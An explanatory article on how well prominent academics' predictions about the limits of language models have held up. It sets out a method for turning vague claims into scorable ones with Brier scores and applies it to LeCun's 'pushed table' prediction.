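# How Eminent Academics' Predictions About the Limits of Language Models Have Turned Out

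## Who made the predictions and what they were about

A large language model is a neural network, a program built from a great many adjustable numbers, that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in it. OpenAI's ChatGPT introduced such models to the general public in November 2022, but linguists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists had already argued about their limits for some years. Some critics predicted that such models would never be able to do certain things, or that progress would soon slow. The best-known of these predictions come from Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, Noam Chomsky, Emily Bender, Douglas Hofstadter, Subbarao Kambhampati and Bryan Caplan, and several can now be compared with what happened. Geoffrey Hinton made the opposite kind of prediction in 2016, when he said he expected AI to overtake radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans,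 within five or perhaps ten years.

Much of the disagreement over these predictions is about which systems they cover. "A language model cannot do this" may refer to a network trained only to predict text, to the same network after further training, or to a product in which the network can run code and search the web. Developers added the further training and then the tools while the debate was going on.

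### How developers train a language model

Developers first collect and clean text, much of it from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the stage called pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network) so that the right token becomes a little more probable. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the formula for the quantity that training drives down. For a text of n tokens it amounts to:

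loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + … + log p(token n, given all earlier tokens)]

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum before the division by n, and a token it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The procedure averages the result over the whole collection of texts. The formula has no term for truth, meaning or the physical world, and several of the academics based their predictions on this. Their opponents answer that a model may have to represent a good deal about the world to predict text well.

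Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 independent experts contributed. Pre-training produces a "base model", which has a broad store of information but only continues whatever text a user types.

Fine-tuning turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training procedure rewards some and penalises others. For chatbots, the reward at first came mostly from people's ratings of the answers, and training made highly rated answers more likely.

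Reasoning models depend on another source of reward. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, or run code to see whether it works, without human judgment. Rewarding the model for answers that pass these checks teaches it to write out long intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before giving an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and invented a justification for each line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on a coffee bean.

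*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tested what reinforcement learning can add by training transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to work out whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the strings were long and the training data contained few long demonstrations, models trained only on next-token prediction failed on strings they had not seen. Adding reinforcement learning improved results on strings of 50 bits. The experiment used one artificial task and small networks trained from scratch, so it gives little evidence of how much a commercial model gains. It does mean that a true statement about what next-token prediction can teach may be false of a model that has also been trained with reinforcement learning.

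It matters which of these methods existed when each prediction was made. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) dates learning from human feedback to 2022–2024 and reasoning through reinforcement learning to 2024–2026. LeCun, Marcus and Hofstadter made their best-known claims in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT. Chomsky and Caplan made theirs in early 2023, when the public had chatbots but no reasoning models. Kambhampati published his main claim in February 2024, months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Hinton was speaking about networks that classify images, a year before the transformer existed.

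Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI progress has come increasingly from post-training (everything done to a model after pre-training) and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas the previous decade's gains came largely from bigger training runs. A forecast that scaling (using more data, larger models and more computing power with the same method) would stop producing gains is therefore different from a forecast that AI would stop improving.

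### Tools, and the difference between a model and a system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "model" for the trained network, such as GPT-5, and "system" for the network together with its chat interface, filters, web access and other software, as in ChatGPT. Developers can let a model send commands to a search engine or a code interpreter and receive the results as text. If the software lets the model do this repeatedly, planning a step, carrying it out and reading the result, people call the system an AI agent.

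Some well-known criticisms of language models depend on whether they are about the model alone or a system that includes one. In *A very very brief history of AI so far*, a set of slides from May 2023, Marcus listed among the faults of large language models that they cannot refer to reliable sources such as Wikipedia to constrain their answers, and that they typically need full retraining to take in new knowledge. Both are reasonable criticisms of a model alone, but they need restating for a system that can look things up. Readers have to decide whether Marcus meant only the model or any system that includes one.

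In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that a "pure LLM" (large language model) does no search, meaning that it produces one token after another without looking for the best answer among several. Systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are, in his words, "no longer pure LLMs". Later in the conversation, though, he described LLMs that generate and rate many sequences as using a very primitive form of search, so there he still called such systems LLMs. It is also unclear whether he would count a reasoning model that works in a single long chain of text, with no second network to grade candidates, as a pure LLM. This doesn't make his technical point wrong, but anyone who scores his predictions has to decide what he meant by the term when he used it.

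### The predictors and their employers

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist who did pioneering work on the neural networks that made modern image recognition possible. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*, he joined New York University in 2003, was founding director of Meta's AI research laboratory from 2013 to 2017, and was Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025. He held posts at both the university and Meta when he made the claims about language models that people now quote.

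Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) described him as the leader of Uber's AI laboratories from 2016, and ITPro Today's *AI Leader Sees Rare Chance Congress Wins Regulation* called him chief executive of Robust AI, a robotics company.

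Noam Chomsky, one of the most influential linguists of the twentieth century, spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later moved to the University of Arizona. In March 2023 he published an essay on ChatGPT in the *New York Times* with Ian Roberts, also a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull, who directed AI work at a technology company.

Emily Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and a former president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for research on language and computers. She made her central claim in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University.

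Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, won a Pulitzer Prize in 1980 for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. In June 2022, he expressed doubts in *The Economist* about GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020.

Subbarao Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He specializes in automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and his claims about language models are about their ability to plan.

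Bryan Caplan is an economist at George Mason University who likes to settle disagreements with public bets. He has no technical background in AI, and his bet was about his own exams.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, did much of the early work on training neural networks and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. In 2016, when he spoke about radiologists, he also worked part-time at Google.

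These academics had different ties to the companies that build language models. Chomsky, Bender and Hofstadter had no role in any laboratory that trained large language models, and Kambhampati and Caplan likewise spoke as university professors. LeCun was a senior scientist at Meta, which trained such models. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* reported that he left to found a company for his own research programme. That company, AMI Labs, works on systems that predict abstract representations of the world instead of words, so he now stands to gain commercially if language models fall short. Hinton, who made the optimistic forecast, worked for a company with a large investment in deep learning. The forecasts therefore do not divide simply into doubts from academics and promises from companies.

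### Why people cite the record

These scientists give evidence to legislatures, sign open letters and appear in the news when governments consider rules for AI. Marcus signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Hinton signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

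The clearest example is the hearing of a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, where Marcus testified beside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he asked that independent scientists get access to AI systems before their wide release, as part of a safety evaluation modelled on clinical trials. He also predicted that in 20 years people would look back and laugh at how unreliable the AI of 2023 was, with its limited reasoning and poor planning. He said artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most mental work as well as people) might take "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He offered that number loosely, in an answer about jobs, but it gave senators some reason to think that the largest effects on employment were decades away.

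The news media still seek such opinions. PBS News interviewed Marcus for *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) on September 29, 2026, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI. Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reports that six days later, on Fox Business, he repeated that self-regulation and the White House's safety framework were insufficient and warned that AI would cost lives. Between those interviews, Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) quoted LeCun dismissing the fears of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as deluded. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) covers a related dispute, in which LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of models that anyone can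 download. Marcus and LeCun both consider language models a poor route to general intelligence, but their views of AI lead them to nearly opposite policies, so their forecasting records alone would not vindicate either policy.

Commentators already cite the record of these predictions, usually without counting how many were right. *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a Vox column reprinted by Portside, counts LeCun and Marcus among the most prominent sceptics of scaling and calls the sceptics' track record "decidedly mixed". Its evidence is a reporter's memory of experts who said that deep learning could never be used for programming, or that some simple task required "true intelligence", and who soon turned out to be mistaken. It names none of those experts and does not count the sceptical claims that held up. The columnist also thought that the people who expected AGI within a few years were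 overconfident.

A fairer test starts with specific, dated statements by named people. These have to be checked in different ways, since a bet with a deadline is not like a theory of meaning. Below are paraphrases of the main ones, in date order.

| Who | Date | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | November 2016 | Deep learning will outdo radiologists within five, perhaps ten, years; stop training them. | Labour-market forecast |
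| Bender, with Koller | July 2020 | A system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. | Theory |
| LeCun | January 2022 | Even "GPT-5000" would never learn that objects move with a pushed table. | One task |
| Marcus | March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall, and scaling alone will not suffice. | Trend |
| Marcus, in an offer to Elon Musk | May 2022 | AI will master at most two of five named tasks by 2029. | Bet (offered, not taken up by Musk) |
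| Hofstadter | June 2022 | GPT-3 has no grasp of how little it understands. | Theory, argued from sample questions |
| Caplan, against Matthew Barnett | January 2023 | AI will not earn A's on five of six exams by January 2029. | Bet |
| Chomsky, with Roberts and Watumull | March 2023 | Language models can describe and predict but cannot explain. | Theory |
| Kambhampati and colleagues | February 2024 | Language models cannot plan, or check their own plans, unaided. | Theory, with tests on planning tasks |
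| Marcus, against Miles Brundage | December 2024 | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten named tasks by end of 2027. | Bet |
| Marcus | January 2025, and lists for other years | No AGI in 2025, and continuing hallucinations, among 25 predictions. | List |

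## How to turn a public statement into a claim that can be scored

Nobody can score a statement such as "language models will never reason" as it stands, because the speaker has not said which models count, what reasoning would look like in a test, or how long to wait. Two honest scorers can fill in these details differently and reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. To reduce this risk, the scorer works in a fixed order. The scorer finds the original words, splits them into separate claims, writes a strict and a charitable reading of each, and sets a rule for what would make each reading true or false, and only then looks at the evidence and gives a verdict.

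### Why vague wording defeats scoring

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has been comparing experts' political forecasts with events since the 1980s. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) gives the example of the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who warned in the 1990s that expanding NATO eastward could set off a nationalist backlash in Russia. Friedman's columns contain many similar warnings, and Tetlock complains that nobody can work out how accurate they have been. People take "could" and "might" to mean anything from about a 10% chance to about 85%, and pundits seldom give a time frame or the conditions under which they expect the event.

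Tetlock contrasted Friedman with Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska who had entered a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies. Its organisers wrote questions with clear outcomes and dates, and Flack gave probabilities for hundreds of them, so Tetlock knows Flack's record in detail. When Tetlock's team invited well-known pundits to take part, more than 90% declined. Some said they were not in the business of making predictions.

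Listeners sometimes judge a vague forecast by how positive it sounds rather than by the probability the forecaster had in mind. The psychologist Teigen (2025) recalled an experiment with two imaginary forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October and one who said it was "not quite certain" that it would. Two thirds of the people he asked thought the forecaster who said "not quite certain" had the higher probability in mind. He told another group that the price had reached $20, and two thirds of them thought the forecaster who said "possible" had been more right.

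By this standard, a scientist who says "never" does better than a columnist who says "might", because "never" commits the speaker to an answer, though it leaves the other gaps open.

### Step 1: find the original words

The scorer needs the original recording or text, including any hedges and any deadline the speaker gave. The scorer also needs its date and, for an interview, the question the speaker was answering. The date shows which systems existed at the time, and so what the speaker could have meant by "language model".

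Paraphrases of a prediction usually leave out its hedges. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked the forecasts of Ed Zitron, a widely read critic of the AI industry. A Reddit post had counted as wrong a prediction by Zitron that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had actually written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. Luu also asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the linked posts, and found that the list misstated some of the predictions, generally in a way that made Zitron look wrong. Luu made these corrections even though he considers Zitron's record very poor. Anyone who scores predictions from summaries, whether written by people or by machines, will miss errors like these.

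### Step 2: split the statement into parts

A critic might say, "Language models will never reason, because they only predict the next word, so the boom will end and governments should fund something else." That invented sentence contains four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

"Will never reason" is a claim about what a model can do, and a test can settle it once someone defines reasoning. "Because they only predict the next word" is a claim about mechanism, which can be true even if the claim about ability turns out false, for instance once developers add reinforcement learning. The forecast can also come true for some other reason when the claim about mechanism is false. Luu similarly writes that a forecaster may be correct every time with reasons that are all wrong. "The boom will end" is an economic forecast, which depends on interest rates, prices and customers as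 well as on the technology. "Governments should fund something else" is advice, which later events can't make true or false, although it may lose its justification if the forecast behind it fails. Hinton's 2016 remark on radiologists also mixes a forecast about software with advice to stop training them.

A single grade for a prediction with several parts can hide which parts came true. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review that has published forecasts and graded them itself since 2018, predicted that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. Its *The Calls We Got Right* grades the forecast "partial" because opposition did become a major campaign issue, but the effect on November's results was still unknown. Graded separately, the part about opposition was right and the part about elections is not yet due.

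Some claims are conditional, such as "if companies do nothing except build bigger models, progress will stall". If the companies also did other things, the condition was not met, so the forecast was not tested.

### Step 3: write a strict and a charitable reading

The strict reading of a statement is its literal meaning, and the charitable reading is the most defensible meaning that its wording and context allow. The two can lead to different scores. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get a significant share of the market. According to Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, a summary of a book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, the forecast looks plainly wrong given the iPhone's later 42% share of US smartphones, but defensible given its 6% share of all mobile phones worldwide. Ballmer did not say in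 that sentence which market he meant, so the scorer has to look at the rest of the interview.

Charitable interpretation needs a limit, because otherwise any wrong forecast could be reinterpreted as correct. A reasonable limit is to accept a narrower meaning only if the speaker expressed it at the time, in the same text or in others from the same period. For example, LeCun's distinction between "pure" language models and systems that search can inform the reading of one of his old claims only if he was already drawing that distinction when he made the claim.

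Scorers need to write down both readings before they look at the results, because otherwise the outcome tends to influence which reading they choose. Luu reports that admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy of 86% for a set of his predictions, but Luu found 7% when he checked the same set. He also describes futurists counting their predictions as correct when they came true many years late.

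### Step 4: fix the resolution rule

The resolution rule specifies in advance what would count as success or failure. For claims about language models, it has to cover at least the points below, which use the invented claim that a language model will never be able to count the letters in a word as an example.

| Point to settle | One possible answer for letter-counting |
|---|---|
| Which systems count | Strict reading: any language model on public sale. Charitable reading: only a network trained on next-token prediction alone. |
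| Tools | None. With a code interpreter, one line of code does the counting. |
| Varied prompts | 100 words, some long, rare or made up, with the question phrased in several ways. |
| Success rate | 95 correct out of 100, or the score that careful people get on the same list. |
| Contamination | The scorer generates the words at random on the day of the test, so the model cannot have seen the answers. |

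When a critic publishes a question that a model got wrong, the question and often its answer end up on the web, where developers collect training text. A later model that answers it correctly may have learned only that one answer. Varied prompts guard against this, and they should include some for which the usual answer is wrong, so that a model can't pass by repeating it.

The success rate distinguishes a demonstration from reliable performance, and measuring it takes more trials than people expect. A model with a true success rate of only 86% would still answer 20 varied questions out of 20 correctly about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.049). To rule out a true rate below 95% with the same confidence, the scorer needs 59 correct answers in a row. A single result, whether a success in a company's video or a failure in a critic's screenshot, is therefore weak evidence of what a model can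 do reliably.

A precise rule can also test a different claim from the one the speaker made. The Youth Times' *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), an article reprinted from the *Harvard Business Review*, takes the vague forecast that Facebook will "likely remain the dominant social network for years to come" and offers a scorable alternative, a forecast made with 95% confidence that Facebook will have more than 2.5 billion monthly users a year later. If Facebook passed 2.5 billion users but a rival grew larger still, the numerical forecast would come true and the original would fail. The scorer should ask whether the speaker would have accepted the rule as a fair version of the claim.

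### Step 5: give a verdict

A claim is right if it passes on both readings and wrong if it fails on both. It is partly right if it passes on only one, or if only some of its parts came true. It is not yet due if its deadline hasn't passed. It cannot be scored if no observation could contradict it. Luu left Zitron's forecast about OpenAI out of his count for this reason, since a company that spends more than it earns must either find money or close. A quick way to spot such a claim is to check whether anyone would have predicted the opposite.

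Even with careful preparation, judges disagree about what happened. The best evidence comes from Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, whose method resembles this procedure. They took 237 events from 14 published forecasts, mostly about Iran, Iraq, South Africa, Sudan and terrorism. One group of readers inferred the probability that the forecasts gave each event. Other people, who had not seen the forecasts, judged whether the events had occurred. When two of these judges both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time, and 50 of the 237 events never received a settled answer. One forecast was that Tehran would probably end up "backing down" over its nuclear programme, and two people could easily differ on whether it had.

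Anyone scoring AI predictions should use at least two judges and not tell them who made each claim. Hiding the name will only partly work for famous quotations, because judges may recognize them.

How a scorer counts partly correct predictions also affects the success rate. The *State of AI Report* has graded 69 of its forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partials earn nothing, or 57% if each earns half a point.

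### What to do with "never" and "cannot"

"GPT-3 cannot do this" is a claim about one system at one time, and a scorer can check it by testing that system. "Language models cannot do this", when it refers to the whole type, also covers models that nobody has built yet, so "cannot" here means much the same as "never".

One clear counterexample refutes a "never" claim if it meets the resolution rule, which specifies the kind of model, the conditions and the success rate. No amount of waiting can confirm the claim, so without a deadline it can only be scored as wrong or not yet due.

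A claim that language models will never do something can be proved wrong but not conclusively proved right, which biases the totals. Suppose a critic made ten such claims, and after four years two have failed and eight still stand. Counting only the settled claims gives a success rate of zero, which is unfair to a critic who may turn out to be right about most of the ten. Counting the eight as right is too generous, because they could still fail. It is better to list them as not yet due and report separately how long each has survived. A scorer can also add a checkpoint, such as "still true at the end of 2026", as long as it is clear that the scorer chose the date and the critic did not.

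### The Brier score and the skill score

Right and wrong are crude grades when forecasters differ in confidence. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a finer measure in 1950. For a single forecast,

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible result. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Over many forecasts the scorer takes the average, and a single score says little, since a forecaster who is rightly 90% sure will still be wrong one time in ten.

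The measure rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The announcement doesn't affect q(1 − q), so the forecaster does best by announcing q. The plain gap between p and o doesn't reward honesty in this way, because someone who believes that the chance is 70% does best to announce 100%. Lehner and colleagues used the plain gap because readers find it easier to understand, but they acknowledged that it is not a proper scoring rule.

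Published Brier scores come in two versions. The simpler one uses only the squared error for "it happens" and runs from 0 to 1. *How Much Better Can We Get* (Tetlock, 2016) adds the squared error for "it does not happen", so its scale runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who says 90% and is wrong scores 0.81 on the first scale and 1.62 on the second. Anyone comparing an AI critic's score with scores from a forecasting tournament has to check which version the tournament used.

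A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions were, and the skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with a simple baseline:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse. One natural baseline is the persistence forecast, which assumes that whatever AI cannot do today, it will still be unable to do at the deadline.

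### Turning words into probabilities

Few academics attach probabilities to their predictions, so the scorer has to supply them. A bet makes this easier, because its stakes imply a probability. For ordinary words, the scorer can use surveys of how people interpret them. Collins reports in *How likely is “likely”?* that in the survey behind the *Harvard Business Review* article, 90% of the answers for "always" fell between 90% and 100%, and 90% of those for "likely" between 55% and 90%. The *Harvard Business Review* article found that a "real possibility" could mean anything from about 20% to 80%.

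"Never" is firmer, but still weaker than its literal meaning. Hancock and Volante (2020), in *Quantifying the qualities of language*, asked students to place 57 expressions on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 11.3 for "never" and 85.3 for "always". Answers for "never" varied widely, and because none could be below zero, a minority of high answers probably pulled the average up. The students were also rating the words on their own, and a scientist who writes "never" about a particular machine may mean it more literally.

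It seems reasonable to read "never" as 90%, 95% or 99% confidence that something will not happen. These numbers are thresholds on official scales. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, NATO's "highly likely" begins at 90%, the European Food Safety Authority's "extremely likely" at 95%, and the UN climate panel's "virtually certain" at 99%. The table shows how each reading scores on a single claim and on a made-up set of ten "never" claims with deadlines, one of which failed. The persistence forecast, which gives a 100% probability that nothing will change, scores 0.10 on that set.

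| "Never" read as | Brier score if the claim fails | Brier score if it holds | Average over ten claims, one failed | Skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.093 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.098 | 0.02 |

The choice of number makes little difference to the average, but it lowers the skill score from 0.10 to almost zero. A person who says "never" with near certainty is making almost the same forecast as persistence, and so can hardly beat it. Against a baseline of always saying 50%, the same critic would have a skill score above 0.6 on any of the three readings.

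The scorer's interpretation affects the score more when a forecast uses hedged words. If someone calls an event "likely" and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.30 if the scorer reads the word as 55% and 0.81 if the scorer reads it as 90%. If someone calls an event a "real possibility" and it happens, the score is 0.64 at the low end of the survey's range (20%) and 0.04 at the high end (80%). The scorer's choice can therefore affect the score more than the forecaster's knowledge does.

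Someone who already knows the outcome might also bias the number toward it. Lehner and colleagues tested for this by comparing forecasts that their readers had interpreted years afterwards with ones interpreted in advance. The later interpretations did not make the forecasts look more accurate. But the readers were mostly former analysts and policy staff reading documents on foreign politics, and people who have taken sides over AI may be less detached. It is safer to take the number from several readers who do not know the result, or to report the score for a range of numbers.

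### One forecast through all five steps

The 2024 *State of AI Report* predicted that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a research paper "generated by an AI Scientist". This prediction is a neutral test case for the procedure.

The original wording is a single published line with no hedge or probability. The report's predictions cover the year ahead, so the deadline is the end of that year. The line contains no explanation, economic forecast or advice to separate from the prediction.

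On the strict reading, the organisers must accept the paper and include it in the programme. On the charitable reading, the paper only needs review scores good enough for acceptance. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference and are usually easier to get into, but the forecast included them, so a workshop paper counts on both readings.

Under the resolution rule, any system counts if it produces the whole paper without a person rewriting the text. The system may use tools, because it has to run experiments. One success is enough, since the forecast was about "a" paper. The paper must not reproduce published work, because copying is the equivalent of contamination here.

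The Japanese company Sakana AI then built a system, AI Scientist-v2, that wrote a paper good enough to clear the review threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Sakana withdrew the paper under a prior agreement. The forecast is therefore partly right, since it holds on the charitable reading but not on the strict one. The *State of AI Report* lists it among the calls it got right, and there is a good case for that, because the withdrawal was planned and is not evidence of the paper's quality. Testing the broader claim that AI systems can reliably write publishable papers would require counting how many of their submissions pass.

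If the scorer treats the unhedged wording as 90% confidence, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.01 on the charitable reading and 0.81 on the strict one. At 99%, the scores would be 0.0001 and 0.98. For this forecast, the meaning of "accepted" affects the score far more than the probability chosen.

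## LeCun's claims about what language models can never learn

Yann LeCun is one of the few critics to name a specific thing he said a language model would never learn. He did so on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, when the best-known language model, GPT-3, had learned from text alone.

### The object on the pushed table

Fridman had asked how far machines could get by learning from images and video. LeCun answered that a machine has to learn how the world works through a rich channel such as vision. According to the interview transcript, he added, "I don't think we can train a machine to be intelligent purely from text." As an example, he said everybody knows that if he pushes a table, an object on it will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, so even the most powerful machine trained on text, a "GPT 5000", is "never gonna learn about this".

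LeCun predicted that no machine trained on text will learn this fact, on the premise that nobody has written it down. He also claimed more generally that text alone cannot make a machine intelligent. He hedged the premise with "I believe" and the general claim with "I don't think", but he did not hedge the prediction or give it a deadline.

LeCun's claim that no text explains why an object on a table moves when the table is pushed is doubtful. Introductory physics textbooks explain static friction with similar cases, such as a crate that rides along on the bed of a truck. Nobody can search all the text in the world for an explanation that uses a table, but LeCun gave one himself. He told Fridman that the object will move "because it's sitting on it", and the transcript is on the web.

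The prediction would not follow even if the premise were true. A model trained to predict the next token can learn a regularity without reading an explanation of it. Novels, accident reports and removal firms' instructions often mention what happens to the things on a desk, trolley or tray when somebody moves it. A sentence about a man who shoved his desk and spilled his coffee is a small piece of evidence about how desks and cups behave, and a large collection of text contains many such sentences.

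GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, fourteen months after the interview, answered the table question correctly, and LeCun's critics still cite that answer. The prediction may have failed sooner, since an earlier model could have answered correctly without anyone publishing the result. GPT-4 accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI did not disclose its training data, so a defender of LeCun can argue that it did not learn "purely from text".

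Contamination is the more serious worry, because LeCun's remark became famous and people who quoted or discussed it usually gave the answer. This is less of a concern for GPT-4 than for its successors. OpenAI said at GPT-4's release that the great majority of its pre-training data ended in September 2021, four months before the interview, but that a small amount was newer, so contamination remains possible.

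### Questions that a model cannot have read

Later models need to be scored on new questions, a problem that Gary Marcus's published examples had already raised. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, a blogger gave an advanced version of GPT-3 the same questions, word for word, that Marcus had used to show GPT-2's failings. He then tried "a conceptually similar example" for each, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's own examples by hand, and concluded that OpenAI had not.

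A single similar example is a weak check when its answer follows the same pattern. The table below varies the physics of LeCun's question so that the right answer changes too.

| Situation | What happens when someone pushes the table |
|---|---|
| A cup stands on the table, and the push is slow. | The cup moves with the table. |
| A lamp hangs from the ceiling just above the table. | The lamp stays where it is. |
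| A cup stands on the floor under the table. | The cup stays, unless a table leg hits it. |
| A marble lies on the smooth tabletop, and the push is sudden. | The marble lags behind and rolls towards the trailing edge. |
| A tall, narrow vase stands on the table, and the push is violent. | The vase probably topples backwards. |

A model that had only absorbed LeCun's remark would get the first cup right and the lamp wrong.

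Critics who report failures need a varied set of questions too. The computer scientists Ernest Davis and Vijay Saraswat argued informally over a single ChatGPT answer to a question about whether one object would fit inside another. Davis thought the wrong answer was "pretty good" evidence, though "not decisive", that ChatGPT's grasp of size and containers was unreliable. Saraswat replied that the prompt and the answer did not establish anything. Davis's conclusion is easier to support, because reliability is a demanding standard and a plain error on a simple question counts against it, but neither of them could estimate an error rate from one question.

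LeCun's next well-known challenge, in 2023, was a puzzle about interlocking gears. In a version that circulated that spring, seven gears stand in a circle, each meshing with the gears on both sides. The question is which way gear 7 turns if gear 3 turns clockwise. The answer is that the gears jam and none of them turns. Meshed gears must turn in opposite directions, so in a straight row the odd-numbered gears would all turn the same way, and gear 7 would turn clockwise. In the circle, gear 7 also meshes with gear 1, which would have to turn clockwise too.

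This puzzle is easier to vary than the table. With eight gears in the circle, all of them can turn again, and gear 7 goes clockwise. If the scorer removes one gear from the circle of seven, the remaining six form a row and can turn. A person who understands the rule gets all of these variants right, while a system that has memorized the answer to the famous version gets only some. The puzzle does not count as a failed prediction by LeCun, because a hard question tests the models that attempt it and is not a forecast about later ones.

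### LeCun's reply

LeCun does not accept that correct answers to such questions show understanding. He attributes them to developers fine-tuning models on the questions people are likely to ask. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, from March 2024, he says that people's questions are similar enough that developers can cover perhaps 80% of them by collecting good answers and training on those. The model has plenty of capacity to learn them, but an enormous set of other prompts remains uncovered. He made the same point in his later conversation with Manyika, saying that a system that seemed very clever can look "totally stupid" because nobody trained it on one particular version of a question.

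This reply may be a fair description of some models, but it does not support LeCun's 2022 prediction. He said then that a machine trained on text would never learn the fact because no text contained it, not that it would learn the answer and fail on variations. The most generous reading his words allow is that no machine would learn the fact from text unless somebody had first written the explanation down. GPT-4's answer counts against that reading too, because most of its training data predates his prediction.

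LeCun's prediction about the pushed table was **wrong**. GPT-4's training on images and newer data leaves a small doubt, but one much too small to support "never". Reading "never" as 90% to 99% confidence gives a Brier score between 0.81 and 0.98.

The reply contains a better claim than the one it defends, namely that models only repeat answers to questions resembling those in their training. If that is true, their scores should fall sharply on unpublished questions, which anyone can test with varied sets like the one above. LeCun would have to say beforehand which variations a model should fail on, because otherwise any success can be explained afterwards by assuming that someone fine-tuned the model for that case.

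### How much a child sees and how much a model reads

LeCun's general thesis, that text alone is too poor a source, does not depend on the table example. His best argument for it is a calculation he gave Lex Fridman in 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A large language model trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, or 10^13 tokens of about two bytes each, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, the child's visual cortex has received about 10^15 bytes, some fifty times as much as the model.

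The figures are uncertain. The blogger who compiled the *Highlights* found an estimate for the optic nerve that works out at about 2 megabytes per second, a tenth of LeCun's number. He also found a public collection of text with 30 trillion tokens, three times LeCun's figure. With both changes, the child has taken in about twice as much data as the model, rather than about fifty times as much. LeCun could add data from touch, which he thinks has a similar bandwidth to vision.

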